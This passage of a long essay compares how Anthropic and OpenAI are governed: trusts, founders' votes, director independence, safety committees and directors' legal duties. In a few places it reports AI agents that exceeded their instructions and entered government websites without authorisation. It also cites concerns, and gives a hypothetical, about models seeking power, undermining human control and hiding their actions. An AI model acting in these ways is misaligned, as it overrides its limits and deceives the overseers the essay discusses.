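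If the special votes do not count, Class A holders could in principle end the trust alone, but the founders' own Class A shares would still be a serious obstacle. With at least a seventh of the Class A votes, the founders could come very close to blocking an 85% majority. Either way, investors would find it very hard to end the trust while the founders supported it. The trust would be in far more danger if the founders turned against the trustees.

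### How OpenAI's directors choose one another

The OpenAI Foundation's directors elect their own successors. Shareholders, employees and the public have no vote. Altman, Microsoft and the staff did much to shape the settlement of November 2023, but it formally took effect because the directors then in office agreed to it. When Altman, the chief executive, rejoined the board in March 2024, he regained a vote on its membership. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, are independent of management and own no shares in the company, as Anthropic (2026) stressed when it announced Bernanke's appointment.

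The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI's operating company and can veto major transactions. Fried and Reiter note that the Foundation's safety committee can block any company action related to safety or security, not only a release. The Foundation can also dismiss the company's directors at any time, but because nearly the same people sit on both boards, this right matters little unless the boards come to have different members or most of the Foundation's directors turn against a colleague.

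The example of a 90% vote has a different result at OpenAI. At the restructuring, outsiders held 74% of the shares. If the holders of 90% of those outside shares wanted to remove some of the company's directors and the Foundation did not, they would have 0.9 × 74%, or 66.6%, of the total, less than a tenth of a percentage point short of the two-thirds they need. With 95% of the outside shares, they would have 70.3% and succeed. But they could remove only a third of the board within twelve months, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

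Directors of the OpenAI Foundation can remove one another, as four of them did with Altman in November 2023, but shareholders cannot remove a director, however large their majority. A state attorney general can intervene over a breach of duty, but poor judgement is not usually a breach. The Foundation's directors therefore depend on their colleagues for their seats, as Anthropic's trustees do. OpenAI has no equivalent of the kill switch that could end Anthropic's arrangement.

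### Founders with votes and founders with shares

The same test also makes Anthropic look rather like the companies that founders control outright. If 90% of the votes not held by founders backed a proposal that the founders opposed, total support would be about 43% at Alphabet, assuming Larry Page and Sergey Brin voted together. It would be about 35% at Meta and about 16% at SpaceX, the parent of xAI.

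Anthropic differs most from Meta and SpaceX in how its board is elected. Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to fill every seat on Meta's board. Elon Musk can fill every seat on SpaceX's board because he has a majority in both groups that elect directors. Anthropic's founders can fill three of seven seats, and they must first agree among themselves. If they deadlock, the other stockholders decide. Meta and SpaceX have no equivalent rule because each has a single controlling founder.

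Zuckerberg and Musk have their votes because they own many shares, so they lose a lot of money if their companies do badly. The Class F share has no claim on profits. Anthropic's founders still own a great deal of ordinary stock, but if they keep their pledges, their control will depend less and less on having money at risk. This frees them to put the mission ahead of profit, but it also means that a founder who manages the company badly in later years will lose less money.

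Founder control has become common. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) compared Anthropic's plan with the structure at the software company Palantir. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Ritter also found that technology companies with more than one class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

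These returns are some evidence against the view that investors always suffer when founders keep control. But founders of unusually promising companies are best able to insist on extra votes, so the votes may have contributed little to the returns. Three years is also too short to test institutional investors' main complaint, that founders become entrenched and do more harm over time. And share returns don't measure whether a company has kept to a public mission.

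### Is Anthropic's trust powerless?

The longest-standing doubt about Anthropic's trust is that it may be unable to do anything important. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust. Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything the stockholders disliked, and outsiders could not check because it had not published the trust agreement. A follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, added that the trustees had been slow to use the powers they did have. Two trustees had left without being replaced, and the trust had not filled a vacant board seat.

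Anthropic told investors in its 2026 prospectus that the trust can generally elect and remove its directors, who will be a majority of the board. The trust has used its power to elect, most recently by appointing Narasimhan in April 2026. The investors critics most feared also have less power than before, because Amazon and Google hold stock without general votes and the public cannot outvote the founders. There is therefore much less reason to worry that impatient investors would abolish the trust to protect their returns.

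The worry about the founders is stronger. Suppose the trustees come to believe that Dario Amodei is taking unacceptable risks. If all four of the trust's board seats are filled, those directors can outvote the other three and dismiss him as chief executive, and stockholders cannot vote to stop them. He would remain a director because the founders control his seat. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders could then ask the employees to help them overrule the trust.

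OpenAI's experience suggests how such an appeal might go. 97% of its employees signed a letter supporting their dismissed chief executive, and they had to threaten to leave because they had no vote. Anthropic's employees could instead back their chief executive by voting the Class E stock. That would be more orderly and put the company in less danger of collapse, but it would also make the trustees easier to defeat. Employees with valuable shares might side with the founders for the same reasons OpenAI's staff backed their chief executive, including loyalty and money.

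But on this reading, the founders cannot overrule the trust alone, and employees might refuse to help them. Many people joined Anthropic because of its stated concern with safety. If the trustees showed them good evidence that the chief executive had behaved recklessly, their votes might protect the trust. OpenAI's directors lost partly because they gave their staff no such evidence. Anthropic's trustees would have at least as much reason to prepare a written case that employees could believe.

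Outside a crisis, the trust influences Anthropic indirectly. Popular AI notes that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise, and they can choose directors who share their concerns. According to loops, before the listing Anthropic also had to notify the trust in advance of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Such notice is useful only if the trustees have appointed directors willing to act on it.

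The trust can change who runs Anthropic, and ordinary investors have no practical way to stop it while the founders support the arrangement, so "powerless" is too strong. But its power is weakest against the founders, who are the people it would most need to restrain, and the filings cannot show whether the trustees would be willing to confront them. The vacancy in 2026 is slight evidence that the trustees may not be especially vigilant, because if they meant to rely on a board majority in an emergency, they had good reason to fill the seat quickly.

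### The Ben & Jerry's risk

Fried and Reiter worry that the people who guard a company's mission may do too much. These guardians do not answer to investors and gain nothing personally from good results, so they may take a drastic step that damages both the company and its mission. Fried and Reiter named this danger after Ben & Jerry's. They accept that guardians may also do too little, since founders, investors and staff with shares will all press them to give way.

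Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. As part of the deal, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about twenty years the two sides settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021, over Unilever's objection, the independent directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel.

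In response, customers organised boycotts, the directors and Unilever fought several lawsuits, and an activist investor intervened. States including Florida, Texas and New York withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money, according to Fortune. Unilever's chief executive resigned, and the company lost billions in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth. The directors had wanted to end the Israeli company's sales of the ice cream, but the next year Unilever overrode them and ensured that those sales could continue indefinitely. Unilever spun off its ice-cream businesses in 2025.

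Fried and Reiter think the same thing happened at OpenAI in 2023. The directors nearly destroyed the company by firing Altman, apparently in part over safety. Several researchers known for caring about safety later left to start competing companies, and OpenAI may have ended up less safe than before.

The Ben & Jerry's case is the better example of directors bringing about the opposite of what they intended, because their aim was clear and the result was plainly the reverse of it. It is harder to say how much of Unilever's loss they caused, because the company had other troubles at the time, including a failed bid for a large consumer health business. Whether the OpenAI case fits depends on what its directors were trying to do. WilmerHale's review ruled out product safety as the cause of Altman's dismissal. Later testimony complicated that finding, but most of the known complaints were about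 his honesty and management. If the directors mainly wanted a chief executive they could believe, they failed, but that is different from bringing about the opposite of a safety mission.

Two cases are also a small sample, but Fried and Reiter say no other companies have ever had fully insulated guardians who could override investors. The closest comparison is with the Danish foundations that own ordinary businesses. These generally do well under self-perpetuating boards, possibly because a foundation with a large stake in a company loses money when the company suffers. The OpenAI Foundation is in a similar position, since it would lose most of its endowment if OpenAI collapsed, whereas the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had no such stake in Unilever.

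Fried and Reiter nevertheless predict that OpenAI remains exposed. The 2025 restructuring left the Foundation in control, and investors still cannot remove its directors. If the safety committee halted an important release and investors disagreed, they could only argue, sue or withhold money. The present directors, most of whom also help to run the company, seem unlikely to halt a release lightly and at least as likely to intervene too little as too much. But the argument is about the board's structure, and a self-perpetuating board can change its character over a decade without anyone outside having a say.

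A meltdown is expected to be much less likely at Anthropic, because the trustees know that stockholders can end the trust if enough of them agree, and will probably try not to provoke them. Critics have called the trust powerless because of this same feature, and both sides are right. The stockholders' power makes the trust less likely to wreck the company by mistake, but also less likely to stop the company when it should.

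The Class F share complicates this prediction. Fried and Reiter write that if the threat does not deter the trustees, "investors can dump them". But if the founders' special votes count, investors would need the founders' help. The founders still own large stakes in the company, so they would probably help if the trustees seemed about to ruin it. They would have less reason to help if the trustees were only giving up profit for safety, particularly once the founders had donated most of their own shares. Anthropic's investors may therefore be better protected against the company's ruin than against a long period of modest returns.

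Meta and SpaceX do not face this risk, because neither has a separate body that can override the owners for the sake of a mission. Shareholders therefore need not fear that a trustee will halt a profitable product on principle, but the public has to rely on Zuckerberg or Musk to halt a dangerous one.

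## Independent directors and safety committees

When people question who chose a company's directors, the company often replies that most of the directors are independent. A director who neither works for the chief executive nor needs the company's money should find it easier to say no. But rules define independence differently, and even a director who passes every test may know too little about the company to object.

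### Four tests of independence

Stock exchanges list ties that disqualify a director from counting as independent. Under Nasdaq's rules, which apply to Anthropic, a director is not independent if she has worked for the company in the past three years, or if she or a close relative has received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months of that period, excluding her fees as a director. If she is an executive of another organisation, payments between it and the company can also disqualify her if they exceed $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is larger. The board must also decide whether any other tie would interfere with her judgement. Owning shares does not disqualify her, because the rules exist to protect shareholders.

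Delaware courts, which hear many of the lawsuits against American directors, assess each director's independence separately for each decision. They ask whether the director could decide on the merits despite her ties to the people affected. In a 2003 case about the software company Oracle, two Stanford professors on its board had investigated claims of insider trading against the chief executive, Larry Ellison, and other directors. One of the accused also taught at Stanford, and others were donors or possible donors to the university. The two investigators had tenure and stood to gain nothing personally, but they failed to persuade the court that they were independent.

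Delaware's legislature narrowed this test in March 2025. Courts now generally presume that a listed company's director is disinterested if the board has found her independent under the exchange's rules, and a plaintiff needs substantial, specific facts to overcome the presumption. OpenAI is not listed, so the presumption does not apply to its directors.

OpenAI's public test of independence is much shorter and leaves out business ties. When the company announced Altman's dismissal in 2023, it said that its independent directors held no equity in it. Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, also runs Sierra, a start-up whose customer-service software uses models from OpenAI and other developers. Taylor could own no OpenAI shares and still have a commercial interest in what OpenAI charges and when it releases a model.

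Anthropic's standard for its trustees, that they be "financially disinterested", is also about money but is broader. According to Anthropic, trustees own no shares, receive no part of the profits, and are paid only for their time and service.

A computer science professor might own $300,000 of an AI company's shares and earn $100,000 a year consulting for it, with part of that fee depending on the company's profits. She might also be an old friend of the chief executive, who has promised a large personal gift to her research institute.

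| Test | Her shares | Her consulting fee | Her friendship and the gift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq | Allowed | Allowed, as it is below $120,000 | Not on the list, so the board decides | Probably independent |
| Delaware courts | Usually no problem | Depends on how much she needs the money | Could matter a great deal | Depends on the decision |
| OpenAI's 2023 description | Disqualify her | Not covered | Not covered | Not independent |
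| Anthropic's trustee standard | Disqualify her | Disqualifies her, as it depends on profits | Not covered | Not disinterested |

A Delaware judge might consider a director independent enough to vote on a contract for computer chips but not on whether to sue the chief executive. Nasdaq allows independent directors to receive some consulting fees from the company, but any such fee would keep a director off the audit committee, which oversees the company's accounts.

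If she sold the shares and gave up the consulting, she would pass OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests, and probably Nasdaq's too. Only a Delaware court would be likely to question her about the friendship and the gift, and only if somebody sued. This gap is important for a safety body because it may have to overrule the chief executive, and loyalty to him could then matter more than a few shares.

One of Anthropic's trustees has a mild version of this problem. Christopher Stubbs joined the trust less than three weeks after Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences announced that he was stepping down as its senior adviser on generative AI. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reported that he had helped the faculty get access to AI models, including Anthropic's Claude, and that he would stay on its generative AI committee.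 Nothing suggests that he profited, and a customer's adviser may be well placed to criticise a product. But he still advises an institution that buys from the company he helps oversee, and a test limited to his own finances would miss this.

These tests also give little weight to who chose the director. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in selecting Anthropic's first trustees might help preserve the mission, or might raise questions about the trustees' independence. *Co-opted Boards* (2014), by Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen, examined a similar question at ordinary companies. It measured the share of directors who were co-opted, meaning that they joined after the chief executive took office. As that share rose, boards became less likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor performance, even if the new directors were formally independent. By this measure,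 almost all of OpenAI's directors are co-opted, since only Altman and D'Angelo were on the board when it dismissed Altman.

### The controlled-company exemption

Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have a majority of independent directors. Independent directors must also set executives' pay and choose the candidates for the board, since a chief executive who chose the directors would be choosing their own supervisors. A controlled company is exempt from these requirements, but it must still have an independent audit committee, and its independent directors must still meet without management. The reasoning is that a shareholder with most of the votes can replace bad directors and does not need the exchange's protection.

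Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the trust elects most of its board. According to KSL, the company uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. She could not count as independent under any of the four tests because she is the company's president and the chief executive's sister.

This is an odd use of the exemption, which is based on the assumption that a controlling holder can protect its own interests. At Anthropic that holder is the trust, but the exemption benefits a founder, whose committee can challenge one of the trust's four choices of director. The effect is probably small, since the employees would settle any challenge, but the trust is supposed to be a check on management, and its existence has excused Anthropic from a rule that keeps management out of nominations.

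### What outside directors can know

Outside directors work part time, and reports of a safety problem can lose much of their detail before reaching them. Suppose a company's evaluators find that a new model sometimes hides what it has done, and they collect forty examples. Their manager condenses these into a page for an internal safety group, which recommends extra monitoring. The chief executive reads the recommendation and decides that the model is safe enough to release with the monitoring in place. The outside directors then read on a single slide that the company found an issue and mitigated it. Nobody has lied to them, but they lack nearly all the information they would need to disagree with the chief executive's decision.

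OpenAI's safety committee has depended on briefings from management. The journalist Jay Peters reported in September 2024 that the committee would "be briefed by company leadership" on safety evaluations for major releases.

Independent directors of ordinary companies evidently know a good deal about the business. *What Do Independent Directors Know?* (2010), by Enrichetta Ravina and Paola Sapienza, examined directors' purchases of shares in their own companies. Independent directors earned substantially more than the market on these purchases, and only a little less than the companies' executives did. But a board discusses its company's prospects at every meeting, and a director can follow them without understanding how a model behaved in testing.

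Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira explained in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) why making a board stricter can leave it knowing less. In their model, the board both advises and monitors the chief executive, who has information the board lacks. If he shares it, he gets better advice, but the board can also see more clearly where his plans depart from the shareholders' interests, and interfere. He therefore weighs the advice against the risk of losing control.

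As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that good advice is worth 2 to the chief executive, that he loses 10 if the board overrules him, and that the board can overrule him only if he has told it what is going on. If an informed board would overrule him one time in ten, his average loss from telling it is 1, which is less than the advice is worth, so he shares what he knows. If it would overrule him four times in ten, his average loss is 4, so he keeps quiet. He will share only while the chance of being overruled is below A/L, where A is the value of the advice and L is the loss from being overruled. In this example, A/L is 2/10, or one in five.

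The stricter board blocks none of the chief executive's plans, while the friendlier one blocks a tenth of them. Adams and Ferreira concluded that shareholders can sometimes do better with a board that is somewhat friendly to management.

This result is worrying for safety oversight, because the point of a safety committee is to be willing to stop a release. If the chief executive expects the committee to do so often, he has a reason to tell it less. He may not get much from its advice either, since he employs far more AI experts than any committee could contain. But the formula also suggests two remedies. The first is to give the committee real expertise, so that it can offer better advice. If that advice were worth 4, he would keep sharing information until the chance of being overruled reached two in five. The second is to get the information from someone else. The model assumes that the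 chief executive decides what the board hears. If evaluators report to the committee directly, it no longer loses information by being strict.

The 2023 dispute at OpenAI somewhat resembles the model. The outside directors thought Altman told them too little, and Altman had reason to think an informed board might act against him. But the dispute cannot confirm the model, because we do not know whether he would have been more open with a friendlier board, and he denies deceiving this one.

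### Evidence from ordinary companies

Comparing companies with many independent directors to companies with few is a poor way to find out whether such directors help. Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black (2002) found that large American firms with more independent boards did not perform better over the long run. But they also found that unprofitable firms tended to add independent directors, so the group with more independent boards included firms that were already doing badly. Later researchers looked for events that changed a board for reasons unrelated to the company's performance.

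In *The Value of Independent Directors* (2010), Bang Dang Nguyen and Kasper Meisner Nielsen studied sudden deaths of directors at American companies between 1994 and 2007. When an independent director died, the company's share price fell by 0.85% on average, and it fell further if the director held an important post on the board. That is a large drop for the loss of one part-time director. It is evidence that investors valued independent directors, although investors can be wrong, and they were judging the directors' effect on profits.

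After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress and the stock exchanges required listed companies to have independent audit committees, and the exchanges also required boards with a majority of independent directors. Some companies already complied and others had to change, so researchers could also test the effects of independence by comparing the two groups before and after the rules.

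*When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), by Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas, found that adding outside directors made little difference to performance on average. Performance improved at companies that outsiders could easily understand and got worse at companies that they could not. The paper measured this partly by how many stock analysts followed a company and how accurate their forecasts were. This is the most relevant study for AI developers, and its findings are not encouraging, because only a few specialists outside these companies could assess the results of a safety evaluation, even though plenty of analysts follow their revenue.

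Findings about the effects of board independence can be fragile. Vidhi Chhaochharia and Yaniv Grinstein (2009) estimated that chief executives' pay fell 17% more at companies that had to make their boards more independent than at companies that already complied. Katherine Guthrie, Jan Sokolowsky and Kam-Ming Wan (2012) re-examined the data and found that two of the 865 companies accounted for 74% of the estimated effect.

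Some evidence also counts against the more pessimistic reading of Adams and Ferreira. Christopher Armstrong, John Core and Wayne Guay (2014) found that when the rules made boards more independent, the gap between what insiders and outside investors knew became smaller. Companies seem to have adapted by producing more of the information their new directors needed, so stricter boards don't always end up less informed. But the exchanges' rules came with new legal requirements on financial reporting, which made it harder for executives to respond by withholding information. A safety committee without such requirements may not get the information it needs.

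Formally independent boards have also failed badly. Enron's board consisted mostly of outsiders, and an accounting professor chaired its audit committee. A US Senate subcommittee found in 2002 that the directors had ignored repeated warning signs and had three times let the chief financial officer run private partnerships that did business with Enron, despite the obvious conflict of interest. Several directors also had financial ties to Enron. The directors replied that management had misled them, which was partly true, but they had approved some of the riskiest arrangements themselves.

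Boeing is a closer comparison because its failure led to the deaths of 346 people in two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019. Most of its directors were outsiders, but according to a Delaware court's 2021 ruling, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety before the crashes. The directors had not arranged to be kept informed about safety, so they heard about it mainly when management chose to raise it. The court took these allegations by shareholders as true only to decide whether their lawsuit could proceed.

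### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board has a safety committee, which the company created in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Taylor chaired it, and its four members included Altman, who was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June, and Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined when he became a director later that year.

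In September 2024, OpenAI gave the committee authority to delay launches and called it independent. Kolter became its chair, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. Altman and Taylor were no longer on it. The committee moved to the OpenAI Foundation in the 2025 restructuring.

Stokel-Walker reported that, under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. If the committee could act only when a model failed to meet those thresholds, management could avoid a halt by making them easy to meet.

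The committee's independence from the business is more doubtful. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman were on both boards when the restructuring closed, so three of the committee's four members in 2024 also helped to run the company it oversees. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But the overlap probably helps the committee stay informed, since someone who attends the company's board meetings hears about products and deadlines early. Kolter is more independent because he sits only on the Foundation's board, but he may have to work harder to find things out.

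Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Altman or a stand-in ordinarily decides whether to release a model. But CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the safety committee has the final say on new models, including the Astra model that OpenAI released in early September 2026. These descriptions can both be right if the committee can overrule a release decision but seldom reviews one. The details may also have changed, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

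OpenAI held back its models several times in 2026. It paused some of its most advanced training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote that it delayed some larger training runs for longer and restarted one on August 28, after setting new safety and security requirements. In late September it paused training of its most advanced models again, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. Days later it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

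These decisions were costly, but it is unclear whether the committee had any part in them. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributed the September delay to concerns from OpenAI's researchers and did not mention the committee. CNMO科技 wrote earlier that month that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents and that OpenAI had not answered questions about his views.

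The committee is not publicly known to have halted a release. Management may stop doubtful releases itself because it knows the committee could, in which case the power works without being used. The committee may also have pressed for a delay in private, or it may simply have accepted what management told it. Outsiders cannot tell which of these is true, so they cannot tell whether the committee restrains management.

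### Why Paul Christiano joined

The committee gained a specialist in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined it and the OpenAI Foundation's board. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and has worked on testing advanced models for the US government. The Foundation also made him a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he can hear what its directors hear without sharing responsibility for the company's profits.

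Christiano (2026) gives his reasons for joining in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He estimates a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year and a 15% risk within three years, and stresses that these estimates are subjective. He thinks AI may soon be able to do AI research without human help. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, and within six months the field could advance more than it had in almost a decade. Companies also train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which may lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. Christiano thinks recent incidents show that this danger is no longer only theoretical.

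He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed that OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably if it "rises to the occasion". Developers could slow down when necessary, share evidence about risks and work towards common standards. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

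Christiano's appointment is good evidence that the Foundation was willing to have a pessimist on the committee, but weaker evidence about what the committee will do, because one member cannot order a halt unless others agree. It also illustrates a trade-off between expertise and independence, since many of the people who best understand these models have worked for the companies that build them. Christiano left OpenAI five years before his appointment, which is longer than Nasdaq's three-year limit, but a court might still ask about his old colleagues. The appointment has also required him to withdraw from all OpenAI-related work and all model evaluations in his government role.

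### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both chosen by the trust. Narasimhan comes from the drug industry, where a company must show that a product is safe before selling it, and Liddell comes from government and corporate finance. Neither is an AI researcher, so the committee depends more on management's explanations than OpenAI's committee does, where Kolter and Christiano can read the technical results themselves.

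Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, examined how Anthropic decides on releases. Its Frontier Red Team tests each model for abilities that could help cyberattackers, and the company may then delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. The committee helps oversee safety and security. But under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

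The policy makes an important exception when Anthropic wants to proceed mainly because other companies' AI systems already pose similar risks, so that its own model would add relatively little. Both the board and the trust must then explicitly approve the risk report. This gives the trustees a role beyond their usual one of choosing directors. The argument is tempting because any company in a race can say that its rivals will go ahead anyway. But someone must first decide that a report relies heavily on this argument, and executives keen to release a model would have a reason to describe the report differently. Sharma asks who makes sure the company gets the required approvals before it proceeds.

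OpenAI's committee has the stronger formal power because it can halt any release for safety reasons. Anthropic's directors can get a similar result by instructing or dismissing the chief executive, but they would have to act as a board, and the step would be much more drastic. Anthropic's committee has clearer lines of responsibility in one respect, because its two members owe their seats to a body with no financial interest in the company, whereas most members of OpenAI's committee in 2024 owed theirs to a board that included Altman.

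### What a safety committee needs

Sharma suggests that investors should ask who "can make an AI company miss its revenue target". He says a company should specify who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work restarts, and who can override it. Anyone who overrides a pause should record the reasons before the release. Sharma also wants clear consequences for executives who bypass the rules, since otherwise they can proceed first and explain later.

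A pause also costs money. Sharma proposes that the chief financial officer model a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch, including the computing bills that would continue and the promises to customers that the company would break. Anthropic could afford such a delay. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it had about $131 billion on hand, while its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. Even if a delay wiped out a whole quarter's revenue, the loss would be about an eighth of that cash. But the company has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, so a long pause, or several short ones, would be harder to afford. The pressure on its directors is more likely to come from rivals and the share price than from the risk of running out of money.

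The committee also needs its own staff and budget. American law provides a model in the audit committee of a listed company, which hires and oversees the outside auditor, can engage its own lawyers and advisers, and decides how much the company must pay them. It must also have a procedure for employees' complaints about accounting. A safety committee with equivalent powers could hire a few technical staff who answer only to it, commission outside tests, and pay for them without asking the chief executive. Stock exchange rules, which concern financial reporting, do not require OpenAI or Anthropic to give their safety committees these powers.

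Direct access to evaluators may be the most valuable of these resources, and it costs little to provide. The committee could meet a model's evaluators without their managers present, read their full report and ask what they would have tested with another month. In the example of the forty transcripts, this would have recovered most of the information the directors lost. But evaluators who hold shares or want promotion may still soften what they say, and a committee without expertise may not know what to ask.

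In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett argued that each company should have a permanent team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. The team would check whether the company's risk management works, for example whether staff run the tests that the policy requires and whether bad results reach decision-makers. It would not repeat the safety evaluations. Employees could also bring concerns to it. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, does not.

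Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues proposed a different kind of internal audit in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), one that examines a particular AI system before release. The auditors define what the system is for, work out whom it could affect, collect the documents behind it, test it, and weigh the risks. Several of the researchers worked at Google, and they saw an advantage in auditing from the inside because employees can see data and design decisions that companies do not show to outsiders. A board could use Schuett's audit to judge whether it can rely on the company's safety process, and this one to learn more about a particular model.

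Schuett acknowledged that internal audit slows a company down, that management can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on auditors good enough to notice what is wrong. Capture is a serious problem, because an auditor whose pay and career depend on the chief executive faces the same pressures as everyone else who briefs the board. Companies can reduce it by letting the safety committee appoint the head of audit, set the audit budget and approve any dismissal. Staff might still tell the auditors less once they realise that audit reports can stop a launch, which is the problem Adams and Ferreira described, at a lower level of the company. But a chief executive can keep a secret alone, whereas hiding evaluation results from an auditor with access to the files would take the cooperation of many people.

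## Legal duties and who can enforce them

Directors who ignore a safety warning may be breaking a legal duty. The duty restrains them only if someone with the right to sue can obtain the evidence and persuade a judge to second-guess the board. This seldom happens at an AI developer, because most of the people a dangerous model could harm have no right to sue the developer's directors for breach of duty.

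### The duties under each legal form

OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties even though the companies operate from California. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors acted on adequate information, in good faith and for the company's benefit, and they leave a decision alone unless the person suing rebuts that presumption. Judges will usually let a decision stand even if they think it was foolish, but they will examine it much more closely if the directors stood to gain from it personally.

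| Form | Duty | Who may sue | Ownership threshold | How far courts defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit (OpenAI Foundation) | Care and loyalty to the charitable mission | State attorneys general; occasionally someone with a special interest in the charity | None, as nobody owns it | Far, except on self-dealing and departures from the mission |
| Delaware PBC (OpenAI's company, Anthropic) | Balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people affected and the stated public benefit | Stockholders | 2% of the shares; in a listed company, 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less | Very far: an informed, disinterested decision stands unless no person of sound judgement would approve it |
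| Purpose trust (Anthropic's LTBT) | Care and loyalty to the trust's purpose | Those whom the trust agreement names, or someone a court appoints | Depends on the agreement | Far, where the agreement gives trustees discretion |
| Ordinary Delaware corporation (Alphabet) | Care and loyalty to the company and its stockholders | Stockholders, usually on the company's behalf | One share, held since before the alleged wrong | Far, unless directors had a conflict of interest or acted in bad faith |

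The PBC threshold is much harder to meet at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Not For Private Gain valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion at the restructuring, which made the whole company worth about $500 billion and a 2% stake about $10 billion. An employee with $50 million of stock would need 199 colleagues with the same amount to join the lawsuit. Anthropic is listed, so an investor with $2 million of stock can sue alone.

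The threshold applies to lawsuits over how directors balanced the three interests. Other claims, such as self-dealing, probably follow the ordinary rule that one share is enough to sue. But Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, has since 2025 let listed companies set a minimum holding of up to 3% of the shares for anyone suing on the company's behalf.

A stockholder's lawsuit on the company's behalf is called a derivative suit, and any money it recovers goes to the company. The stockholder must first ask the board to sue, or show that too many directors cannot consider the request fairly. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies have such a clause. To win damages from directors, a stockholder therefore usually has to prove disloyalty or bad faith.

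The lawyers who helped to design the trust wrote in 2023 that Anthropic can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. They have good reason to stop trustees from wrecking the company, but much less reason to sue trustees for being too lenient about safety.

### Why the public cannot usually sue

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, but people cannot enforce that mission simply because they are its intended beneficiaries. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

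Courts have long left the enforcement of a charity's duties to a public official. A charity that helps a city's poor could face thousands of lawsuits if each of them could challenge its spending, and it would have to defend itself with money meant for them. Courts sometimes make an exception for a small, well-defined group with a special interest, such as the residents of a charitable home. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, and that breadth makes private enforcement harder.

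The law on PBCs requires directors to consider the people the company affects, but explicitly states that this requirement creates no duty to those people. Someone injured by a model can still sue the company, but that claim is for the injury itself and usually comes after the harm has happened.

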